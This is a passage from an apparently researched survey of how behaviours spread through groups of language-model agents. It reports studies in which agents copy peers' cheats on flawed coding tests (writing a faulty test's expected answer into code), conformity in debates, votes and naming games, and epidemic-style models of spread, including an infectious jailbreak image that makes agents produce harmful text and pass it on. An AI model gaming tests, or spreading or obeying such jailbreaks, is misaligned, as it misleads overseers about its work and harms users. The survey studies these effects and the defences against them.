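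These remarks fit the permission explanation, but the excuse an agent gives isn't always the reason it cheated. After the admission, Kimi agents that cheated were more likely to call cheating normal (20%, up from 8%), yet Kimi agents as a whole cheated slightly less. Some of those that cheated may have decided to do so first and adopted the excuse afterward. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the judges and a human coder agreed only moderately on which remarks counted as claims that cheating was normal.

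Ozer and colleagues also formed 60 teams in which the three agents ran on models from different companies. The cheating rate was 60% with a silent peer, 65% with an honest peer, and 72% with a cheating peer. The researchers treat these results as descriptive because each figure comes from only 60 agents and the random draw gave some teams more cheating-prone models than others.

### Warnings and honest examples

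An honest teammate can prevent much of the copying if it speaks up early enough. In Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat cut copying of an unlabeled cheat by two thirds, but when the system had labeled the cheat "accepted", most agents cheated despite a warning. The permission explanation predicts this, since agents then see an official sign of approval as well as the warning. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the shared file also failed to reduce copying of an accepted cheat.

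Based on these results, Vaid recommends that warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work, and that honest agents be able to reverse an acceptance. The audit line suggests that a reversal would help but wouldn't undo all the damage.

The honest message from Ozer and colleagues' scripted peer only described what the peer had done, without any warning. It still cut cheating by DeepSeek agents from 78% to 45%, a bigger change than the cheating peer produced. The message may have worked as another kind of permission, by showing agents under pressure to pass that they could leave a test failing and explain why.

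Models differ greatly in whether they would give such a warning. More than 90% of the Claude agents read the cheating peer's message, and none of them cheated. Opus 5.5 told its user about the peer's cheating in at least 90% of its final reports and Sonnet 5.5 in 87%, while no other model did in more than 20%. But only two Claude agents answered the peer in the chat, where teammates could have read their objections. A report to the user can't stop the next agent from copying the peer, though it may lead to a correction later.

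Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat raised the share that posted about their own tasks from 3% to 6%, even though the instructions prohibited such posts. Most of these messages pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead directly. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. Cheating was also somewhat less common in the monitored teams, for example 62% compared with 70% when the peer had cheated, but this comparison was exploratory.

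A peer's message can also arrive too late to influence an agent. The scripted member spoke only after every agent had run its tests once, and by then 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the faulty test's answer into their code. They submitted as soon as the tests passed, and none read the message. About 68% of Kimi agents had cheated by that point, compared with 20% of DeepSeek and Qwen agents. Ozer and colleagues conclude that peers influence agents that are still deciding. Gemini is an exception. Only 3% of its agents had cheated before the message arrived, and nearly all of its agents read it, but almost every one went on to cheat whether the peer was honest, dishonest or silent.

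## How models in a group converge on answers and conventions

Agents can change each other's behavior without breaking any rule. When they answer a question together, take a vote or need a shared name for something, each agent sees what its peers chose and may adopt it. A group can abandon a correct answer this way, or settle on a word that its members wouldn't have chosen alone. Most of the experiments use groups running a single model, but several studies of debate combine models from different companies.

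### Two reasons to follow a group

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others who may know better, from normative conformity, in which people follow others to fit in or avoid conflict. A diner who orders what the regulars order may trust their knowledge of the menu (informational) or may just not want to stand out (normative). The remedies also differ. For example, a secret ballot should reduce only normative conformity.

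Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for both. Each model had to vote on whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room. It was told in its prompt that it privately preferred one fruit and that everyone it had asked preferred the other. Neither fruit is the correct answer, so a model that changed its vote wasn't correcting a mistake.

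The researchers then varied single sentences in the prompt. To test normative conformity, they told each model either that everyone would see its vote or that the ballot was secret. Four of the six models followed their peers more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but it conformed much more when the vote would also count in its performance review. To test informational conformity, they told each model either that its peers had seen the room and recorded its wall color and lighting, or that they had not. Five models were more likely to follow peers who had seen it. Llama 3.1 8B didn't conform in any of these tests.

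Who was speaking could also influence the models. Four models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had supported in earlier meetings. Three were more likely to follow a stranger who wore the same color shirt as that speaker, although one was less likely to.

A script supplied the peers' opinions, so these groups were neither uniform nor mixed, and the main prompts described the peers as people. The prompt also assigned the model its preference, which the model may give up more easily than a conclusion it has reached itself. Mentioning a performance review may suggest that the operator wants agreement, and if so, some of the effect is closer to obedience. The effect of a public ballot is harder to explain away, because making the ballot public adds no information about fruit. In Yang's experiment, models moved about as far toward an impersonal number as toward a peer's opinion,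 so pressure to fit in may depend on having an audience.

### How a debate can lose a correct answer

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. The group's answer is the one most agents give at the end. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used a typical version with three agents and two rounds of revision. They prompted each agent to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer.

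Suppose the correct answer to a question is B. Agents 1 and 2 choose B, while agent 3 chooses D and gives a long, confident explanation. A majority vote at this point would produce the correct answer. In the first round of debate, agent 1 switches to D because of agent 3's explanation, so the majority is now wrong. In the next round, agent 2 also switches because both of its peers chose D. All three agents now give the wrong answer, even though none of them lied or introduced new evidence.

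Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Either kind of conformity could explain this, because disagreement from two peers is also some evidence that an agent is wrong. The researchers then told agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, which should weaken any pressure to fit in. Changes from correct to wrong answers didn't become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common. This is weak evidence against normative conformity, since telling a model about a payoff may have little effect on it.

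Raw counts of changed answers can mislead, because a group that is usually right has more correct answers to lose. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) gives an example with a panel of three copies of GLM-4.6. The panel started with a correct majority on 152 of 200 questions and lost 6 of them (4%). It started with a wrong majority on the other 48 and corrected 5 (10%). A wrong majority was more than twice as likely to be overturned as a correct one, yet accuracy fell from 76% to 75.5%.

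In 6,925 debates between copies of the same model, the majority answer changed from correct to wrong 253 times. Stopping every debate before it began would have prevented nearly all of these losses, but also 804 corrections. The risk varied greatly by model family. Debate overturned none of the DeepSeek model's correct majorities, about 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's and an average of 25% for six Qwen models. Claude and Llama agents revised their answers about equally often, so the difference between them came from the direction of their changes.

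Li and colleagues also tried to predict these losses before any debate. They asked each model the same question again alongside a counterargument, which in half of the trials supposedly had the support of two other agents. Model families that changed their answers more often in this test also tended to lose more correct majorities, with a rank correlation of 0.89. There were only seven families, and a model's accuracy before the debate predicted the losses almost as well. Still, the result gives some evidence that a single-model evaluation with the right inputs can predict behavior in a group, at least when the group is uniform.

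On other tasks, the changes help less. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), uniform panels judged whether a source supported a piece of text. When a panel's verdict differed from a single reference agent's, the panel was right 54% of the time on one dataset, 50% on another and 30% on a third.

### What debate does on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't change how likely an agent is, on average, to give the correct answer. This probability is a martingale, which means it can rise or fall in any round of debate, but its expected value after the next round always equals its current value.

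In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and chooses answers in proportion to the tallies. After each round, it adds one point to the matching tally for each answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose that five agents each start with three points for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being correct. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which brings each agent's tallies to six and four and leaves its chance at 60%. If four answer correctly, everyone's chance rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%. These changes cancel out over many debates.

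A simple vote improves accuracy more than debate does. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. Debate makes the agents' answers more alike, which leaves fewer independent errors for a later vote to cancel. In tests on seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72% accuracy. Five agents that voted without discussion reached 77%, compared with 74% for the best form of debate.

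The proof assumes that all the agents start with the same beliefs and see all of each other's answers. It also assumes that every answer counts equally, however good the argument behind it, so it leaves out the persuasive power of better arguments, which is the main reason for holding a debate. Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy stayed nearly constant on most benchmarks, so the theory seems to be a fair approximation for these models. There were exceptions, such as Qwen agents on formal logic, whose accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

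Agents in a mixed group may not start with equal beliefs, so their average accuracy can drift. Suppose agent A has nine points for the correct answer and one against, while agent B has 30 for it and 70 against. A is right 90% of the time and B 30%, an average of 60%. After one round, A falls to an expected 85% while B rises only to 31%, because two new points change a tally of 100 much less than a tally of 10. The average drops to 58% and keeps falling as A moves toward B. If A had the larger tally instead, the average would rise.

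The outcome in a mixed group therefore depends heavily on whether the more accurate model is also less likely to change its answer. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) suggests that it often is, since stronger models switched between correct and wrong answers less often in debates about math. When two different models were paired, their switching rate fell between the rates for each model paired with a copy of itself. Choi and colleagues also tested "heterogeneous agents", but these were copies of one model with different personas, such as a lawyer and a programmer.

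### Debates between different models

Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in groups of three. The table compares the accuracy of a vote before and after debate for some of these groups:

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63% → 59% | 62% → 58% | 88% → 84% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58% → 50% | 52% → 44% | 83% → 76% |
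| One Llama, two Mistral | 53% → 47% | 40% → 28% | 61% → 65% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66% → 64% | 65% → 68% | 88% → 93% |
| One of each | 67% → 65% | 58% → 63% | 87% → 90% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 group-task combinations for mixed groups and 6 of 9 for uniform groups. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, so mixing models made no clear difference to how often debate lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell most in groups that combined Llama with the weaker Mistral model.

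A strong partner can make debate much more useful. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, gave hard math problems to three Llama 3.1 70B agents, then replaced one of them with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In another version, they instructed the gpt-oss agent to argue for a wrong answer. The middle columns show how agents other than the misleading one changed their answers in the first round:

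| Panel | Changed to correct | Changed to wrong | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 1% | 11% | 42% |
| Two Llama, honest gpt-oss | 27% | 15% | 71% |
| Two Llama, misleading gpt-oss | 4% | 40% | 22% |

Changes to a wrong answer include changes from one wrong answer to another, so not all of them replaced a correct answer. The honest panel's figures also seem to include the gpt-oss agent's own answers, which would raise the panel's accuracy even if the Llama agents learned nothing. But one agent in three can add at most 19 points to a group that starts at 42%, so the Llama agents would also have had to improve for the panel to reach 71%.

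Including an honest agent that ran on a different model also helped when another agent was misleading. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that every honest agent had initially solved. In panels of three honest Llama agents, at least one agent no longer had the correct answer at the end on 14% of these problems. When one of the three was misleading, at least one honest agent lost the correct answer on 31%. Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents in that panel with gpt-oss reduced the rate from 31% to 6%.

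Llama's partner, gpt-oss, was probably much better at math, and the experiment had no equally capable partner from Llama's own family. The benefit may therefore come from gpt-oss's ability rather than its difference from Llama, though the results seem to support the view that variety protects a group.

Weaker partners produce the opposite result. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B scored 34% on hard math problems after debate, compared with 59% for teams of Qwen agents alone. Much of this gap probably did not come from the models influencing each other, since mixed teams trailed by a similar amount when their members only revised their own answers. On another benchmark, mixed teams trailed by less with debate (12 points) than without it (15 points).

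In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-4B agents judged whether answers were correct. When they disagreed at first, the agent with the correct verdict gave it up in 35–40% of cases. The best debate group made up of different models scored 84.5%, compared with 87.8% for Qwen3-4B alone. All three models in that group were Qwen models of different sizes and versions, so the result shows that weaker partners can hurt a stronger model, but it doesn't show whether partners from another company would.

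### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups can also go wrong by agreeing too soon. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favor the wrong choice, while facts that only individual members know favor the right one. The group succeeds only if members share the facts they alone know and the others give those facts enough weight.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four Claude agents, which discussed decisions such as hiring or buying property and then voted between two options. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running on other Claude models did so in 17–36%, less than the 50% expected by chance.

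An earlier paper, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), suggests why. It tested groups in which agents held different facts. One agent might know that a river had almost reached a bridge, and another that a fire was blocking a supply truck. GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 73% of the time when they had all the facts, so the tasks were not too hard for them. In groups, however, they mostly agreed on what they all knew and didn't draw out the information that only some of them had.

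Making agents trust each other more would not be a safe remedy, because an agent that believed every peer would do better with hidden facts but worse when a peer lied. In another test by Anthropic, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models. Using hidden facts and handling liars may both be harder in a mixed group, where an agent knows less about how reliable its peers are, but these tests used only uniform or scripted groups.

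### How a population settles on a word

Agents can reach agreement even when none of them can see the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with the naming game. They used populations of 24 agents, all running on the same Llama model or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each turn:

1. Chance picks two agents, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters.
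2. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
3. Each agent sees the other's choice and remembers its last five encounters.

The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a population. At first, the pairs rarely matched. Then one letter became slightly more common, agents that encountered it adopted it, and it soon spread through the population. All the populations reached agreement within about 15 rounds, except those of the older Llama 2, which took longer.

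Chance only partly determined which letter won. Ashery and colleagues examined a version with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memories chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one encounter, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched their partner's and switched from one that hadn't, so the split was still about even. But by the third choice, they chose M 56% of the time.

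The bias came from how the model interpreted its memories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters reversed, it chose Q in only 45%. Differences like this made M more common, which gave other agents more successful encounters with M, and the population came to prefer it. A test of an agent's first choice would have missed this bias, but testing a single agent with different memories revealed it, so a single-model evaluation could find the cause.

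Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn an established letter. They started each population in full agreement, then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. Above a threshold number of committed agents, everyone else switched. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with, ranging from 2% of the population for Llama 3 (one agent out of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

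The researchers left mixed populations to future work. Their results suggest that in such a population, a model that rarely switches from its preferred word could act like a committed minority and lead more flexible models to adopt that word.

### Whether the models only repeat what they have read

Barrie and Törnberg argue that models may agree in the naming game because they learned about such games in training. They also object that the simulation's code makes agents narrow their choices to the last word that matched. If so, the finding that agents keep using successful words would be trivial.

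Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that sticking with a successful word doesn't explain agreement across a population, and could prevent it. Early on, different pairs succeed with different words. If every agent then kept its first successful word, as the models recommend when asked about the game, the population would stay divided. When the researchers asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered that they had one opponent, so they didn't seem to be following a plan for the population.

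Memorization of published results also does not easily explain collective bias, because the direction of the bias differs from model to model. Barrie and Törnberg note that published research influences people too, since economics students are more likely than others to play coordination games as the theory predicts. They suggest testing models on an entirely new game.

The dispute matters more to researchers who want to learn about human societies than to those concerned with contagion. Even if an agent learned from a textbook to match its partner, the partner's choice still causes the agent's.

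### How group size changes the outcome

Larger groups of agents can be more predictable than smaller ones and can reach a different result. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the two-word naming game in populations of identical agents, testing four models separately. They recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for all 1,365 possible states of its memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. In smaller populations, the simulations closely matched the behavior of real agents.

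Simulated GPT-4o agents started out neutral when choosing between "White" and "African". Groups of 3 agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and the model's small bias determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

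Group size can reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues call such gaps between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", and do not mean a conflict with human values.

Different models can reach opposite conventions even when their individual preferences are almost the same. In simulations by Flint and colleagues, all-Qwen and all-Phi populations settled on "her" instead of "his", while all-GPT and all-Llama populations settled on "his". The study did not simulate mixed populations, so its results can't show which word such a population would settle on. Its method could be extended to test this by giving some agents one model's probabilities and the rest another's.

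### When a majority overrides its members' preferences

A group can also get stuck with an opinion that its members would not have chosen if opinions had started evenly split. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In the main simulations, each population had 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, one agent saw the current opinions of all the others and stated its own. The agents gave no arguments and had no memory of earlier steps.

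For almost every model and pair of opinions, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose opinion A:

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, so it runs from −1 to 1. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias toward A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that also runs from −1 to 1.

Whether a group can escape from a majority for B depends on the balance between conformity and bias. Two hypothetical models with the same conformity, β = 2, show the difference:

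| Bias toward A | Chance of choosing A in an evenly split group | Chance of choosing A when 95% support B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.2 | 69% | 6% | Group stays with B |
| h = 0.5 | 88% | 17% | Group returns to A |

With the weaker bias, about 6% of agents choose A when 5% already support it, so support for A barely changes. With the stronger bias, support for A rises from 5% toward 17%, which makes the next agents more likely to choose A, and B loses its majority. The range where a group can get stuck included more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

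De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On one question about gender and sex, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority opinion in a population of 50 Gemma agents, and the change lasted after their removal. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change, and the population returned to favoring renewables. The researchers write that small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a population, but 35 is large relative to a population of 50.

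The lasting change fits the prediction that a population's habits can outlive the agents that started them. It also fits the view that peer text is just another input to a model, because the remaining agents' opinions kept the majority view in every agent's context. As in the naming game, "misaligned" here means contrary to the group's usual preference, which isn't necessarily the better one.

If the same formula holds in mixed groups, adding a less conformist model could get a stuck group to switch, or cause another group to get stuck. Suppose half the agents run on the model with the weaker bias in the table, and the other half run on a model that chooses A 90% of the time whatever its peers choose. Even if 95% of the group starts with B, about half will support A once every agent has updated, and the conformist agents will then switch to A too. If the second model chose B 90% of the time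 instead, it could draw the conformist agents away from A in the same way. This is a prediction, because De Marzo and colleagues tested only groups in which every agent ran on the same model.

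## When a behavior spreads through a population and when it dies out

An agent that copies a peer becomes an example for others, so a behavior can reach agents that never saw the agent that started it. How far it spreads depends on how many agents read each adopter's work, how readily they copy the behavior, and how long they keep doing it. Researchers use the mathematics of epidemics to study this. In most of their experiments, all the agents run on the same model, so predictions about mixed populations still come largely from calculation.

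### Infectious jailbreaks

Some of the earliest work on spread among agents concerned deliberate attacks. An infectious jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its safety rules and pass the input on to other agents. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers planted an altered image that agents tended to choose and that made both partners produce harmful text.

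Each album held ten images, and new images pushed out the oldest, so agents could also recover. Gu and colleagues describe the balance between infection and recovery with one equation:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents that carry the image, and dc/dt is the change in that share per round. β is the chance that a carrier passes the image to a partner without it when the carrier asks the question. γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a round. The first term includes c and 1 − c because a new infection needs one partner with the image and one without. It is halved because only agents that answer can catch the image, and half of the agents answer in any round.

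The image spreads if β is greater than 2γ and disappears otherwise. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%. If γ rises to 0.5 and β stays the same, the image dies out. Early growth is exponential, so a much larger population takes only a little longer to infect. If carriers always infect their partners and never recover, going from a million agents to a billion adds about 14 rounds.

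In Gu and colleagues' simulation of a million agents, almost all were producing harmful text after 27 to 31 rounds. The researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time, but one album was enough in populations of 256. Recovery also affected the spread. In round 16, 78–90% of agents produced harmful text when albums held ten images, compared with 44–56% when albums held two. In a few failed attacks, the image kept spreading but the agents carrying it stopped producing the harmful text, so counting the agents that an input reaches can overstate how many change their behavior.

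Each of these populations ran on a single model, but Gu and colleagues also tested one in which half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP. The image infected almost all agents in both halves. The researchers had designed it to work on both models, so the result shows that mixing models doesn't stop an attacker who knows which ones are present. It is little evidence about whether a harmful behavior that arises in one model will spread to another. The agents also stored every image automatically, without deciding whether to adopt anything. Written instructions to spread harmful content infected no agents.

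Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defense. *Cowpox* (2025) tested a defense intended to make the same simulated population immune. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) analyzed defenses that release a cure, which passes between agents much as the infection does. The population recovers only if infected agents pick up the cure more readily than healthy agents catch the infection or cured agents catch it again.

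### The reproduction number in a mixed population

The threshold in *Agent Smith* is a reproduction number, R, of 1. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) defines R as the number of new cases that one case produces while nearly everyone else is still susceptible. In *Agent Smith*, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and keeps the image for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R is β/(2γ).

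The same reasoning works for a population that combines two models. Suppose, as an invented example, that each adopter's work reaches three agents. Agents on model A adopt the behavior with probability 0.8, and agents on model B with probability 0.05. Then:

R = 3 × (share of A × 0.8 + share of B × 0.05)

| Population | R | New adopters in the tenth generation, from one |
|---|---|---|
| All A | 2.4 | 6,340 |
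| Half A, half B | 1.275 | 11 |
| One quarter A, three quarters B | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| All B | 0.15 | Almost none |

R falls below 1 once B makes up about 62% of the population. Even in the equal mixture, about 45% of outbreaks that start with one adopter would die out by chance, because the first few adopters may reach mostly B agents. A single trial in which the behavior dies out is therefore weak evidence that a mixture is safe.

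The calculation needs only the two adoption probabilities, which a developer could measure by showing the behavior to each model separately. If its assumptions held, tests of single models would be enough to predict what happens in the mixture. The assumptions are:

- Agents read each other's work at random, whichever model they run on.
- Adopters on either model reach three agents.
- An agent's chance of adopting doesn't depend on how many adopters it has seen or which model they run on.
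- The behavior stays the same as it spreads, and few agents have adopted it so far.

The first assumption fails if an operator gives each company's model its own team. If A agents read only other A agents, R among them is 2.4 even when B makes up three quarters of the population.

The second fails if some agents have more readers than others. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) shows that R changes when susceptibility and infectiousness are linked, because the most susceptible individuals make up a disproportionate share of early cases. Suppose three quarters of agents run on B, and adopters on A reach six agents while adopters on B reach two. The average agent still reaches three, but R rises from 0.71 to 1.275.

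Transmission is very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports an experiment with an attack that spreads between agents. In it, 43% of infected agents infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 62% of new infections. These figures exclude agents infected near the end of a run, which had little time to infect others. Checking the work of the most widely read agents could therefore prevent far more spread than checking the same number of agents chosen at random.

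Variety in susceptibility does limit outbreaks in a way that R doesn't capture. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) shows that, for a given average susceptibility, the outbreak is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. In a standard epidemic model, a behavior with an R of 1.275 would eventually reach about 40% of a large population whose agents all adopt with probability 0.425. It would reach only about 23% of an even mixture of A and B, because the A agents adopt early and leave mostly resistant agents behind.

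### How honest work dilutes cheating

In a coding team, honest solutions compete with cheats for space among the examples that other agents see. Hu and colleagues proved a theorem that takes this into account. While cheats are rare,

xₜ₊₁ ≈ R × xₜ, where R = kθ₁/u₀

Here xₜ is the share of cheats among the solutions that pass the flawed grader at step t of a chain. Each agent sees k of the passing solutions before writing its own. θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among those k. u₀ is the chance that an agent passes the grader without cheating when it has seen no cheats.

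Suppose 2% of passing solutions are cheats and each agent sees five. About 10% of agents then see a cheat. If a tenth of those agents copy it, 1% of all attempts are cheats. On easy problems, where 80% of attempts pass honestly, the share of cheats among passing solutions falls to about 1.25%. On hard problems, where 30% pass honestly, it rises to about 3.3%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but fewer honest solutions pass on the hard problems.

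The theorem assumes that agents see a random selection of solutions, respond only to the number of cheats among them, and never cheat without an example. It also applies only when cheating is rare. If agents copy a cheat only after seeing several, cheating can die out when rare but grow once it is common.

Hu and colleagues tested how long cheating lasts in chains of six agents. Only the first agent saw code from a Qwen model they had trained to cheat. Each later agent saw passing solutions that its predecessor had written for other problems. For each model, the researchers chose hard problems that it had solved honestly in at most four of eight attempts. On these problems, cheating remained common among later agents in the Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chains, and it persisted at declining rates in several other models.

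Hu and colleagues estimated R directly for chains that began with the Gemma source. R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when comments in the code justified the cheat, and below 1 without such comments. R was also below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and cheating declined in those chains.

Another experiment added correct solutions to the pool in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains to test the effect of honest work. The formula predicted that cheating would start to decline when these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when none were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. The turning point was close to the prediction, though each condition had only three chains.

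After the first step, every agent in a chain ran on the same model, so these chains don't show how cheating spreads through a mixture. If the formula also holds for a shared pool of solutions from two models, θ₁ and u₀ have to be averaged separately. Suppose again that each agent sees five solutions:

| Agents in the pool | θ₁ | u₀ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All model A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| All model B | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
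| Half A, half B | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Averaging the two R values would give 1.3 and wrongly predict growth. Model B helps prevent growth because it rarely copies cheats and supplies many honest solutions.

A reviewer can also bring R below 1. Hu and colleagues show that a reviewer multiplies R by the chance of accepting a cheat divided by the chance of accepting other passing work. An R of 3.40 falls below 1 only if that ratio is below 0.29. The result assumes that later agents never see rejected work. Vaid found that many agents copied rejected cheats when the record still showed them.

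### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid's Experiment 14 tested whether one cheat could spread through a much larger group. It used 12 networks of 256 agents each. In every network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna, were under test. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. The record did not label any code as accepted.

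On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. When the honest planted agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%.

Most of the cheating in the first round can't have been copying. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, about 3% of the agents under test, so most of the 11% that cheated had no cheating to copy. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbor did, and tested two explanations in Experiment 13. Group size made little difference, since at most 2 of 159 agents cheated in large or small teams with an empty record. But 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none in teams of the same size with an empty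 record. Agents can apparently learn from honest teammates' failures that the honest route doesn't work.

The growth from 11% to 30% therefore probably reflects both copying and a reaction to failure. The gap between 44% and 2% may also overstate the effect of a cheating neighbor, because such neighbors were more common in later rounds, when agents had seen more failures.

The problem itself mattered even more. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, although Vaid had planted a cheater in every network. Each agent worked on only one problem, so none of them had cheated earlier and then stopped. An estimate of R from one task may therefore be useless for predicting spread on another, even when the model and the network are the same.

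### Whether one example is enough

Some behaviors spread only when several peers support them, unlike a disease, which can pass between people in a single contact. Sociologists call this complex contagion. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found this pattern when they told each agent that a certain number of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then had it adopt or decline the claim.

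An agent's chance of adopting a claim followed an S-shaped curve as more peers endorsed it, staying low at first, then rising steeply and leveling off. A plausible claim had an even chance of adoption after about three endorsements from experts, but needed more than nine from unreliable sources. Agents instructed to be credulous adopted claims after one endorsement, while those instructed to be skeptical never adopted them. Agents that expected a heat wave or a cold snap needed more peers to persuade them that the temperature would be 22°C.

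A reproduction number measured from one adopter can badly underestimate this kind of spread. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of adopting a belief after one endorsement and a 60% chance after three. One believer with six readers produces 0.06 new believers on average, so the belief seems harmless. Three believers with the same six readers produce 3.6, so a safety test with a single planted peer would miss the danger.

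If an agent needs several endorsements before it adopts a behavior, the behavior should spread further in a clustered network, where an agent's neighbors are also connected to each other and can reinforce one another. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated the spread of a belief through networks of 30 agents. On average, 67% of agents ended up holding the belief in clustered networks, compared with 43% in random ones.

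In Vaid's networks, cheating spread slightly further when links were random (34%) than when they were clustered (26%). The experiment had little power to detect such a difference, but the direction fits the idea that seeing a single cheat is usually enough to prompt another. Vaid's other results are also consistent with this. For GPT-5.6 Terra, seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating by 41 percentage points, and seeing two more added only 10.

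A belief may persist in a population after the original believers are removed. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers until the whole population agreed, then removed the permanent believers. The others kept the belief even after the last one was gone, much as majorities outlasted their stubborn members in the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. However, the models were small (Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B) and gave one-word answers without discussion, so frontier agents may behave differently.

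### When the bad example is gone

Vaid tested persistence more directly by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. In Experiment 7, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record on the first. The cheating carried over to a new task, but both problems came in the same conversation, so the earlier cheat was still in the agents' context.

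In Experiment 11, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. With 168 agents in each condition, chance could easily explain a difference that small. These results fit the view that peer text is one more input, because most of the effect disappeared when the new agent couldn't see the original text. They don't show that notes are always safe, since the experiment gave the first agent no reason to recommend cheating to its successor.

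### Ideas that carry instructions to spread them

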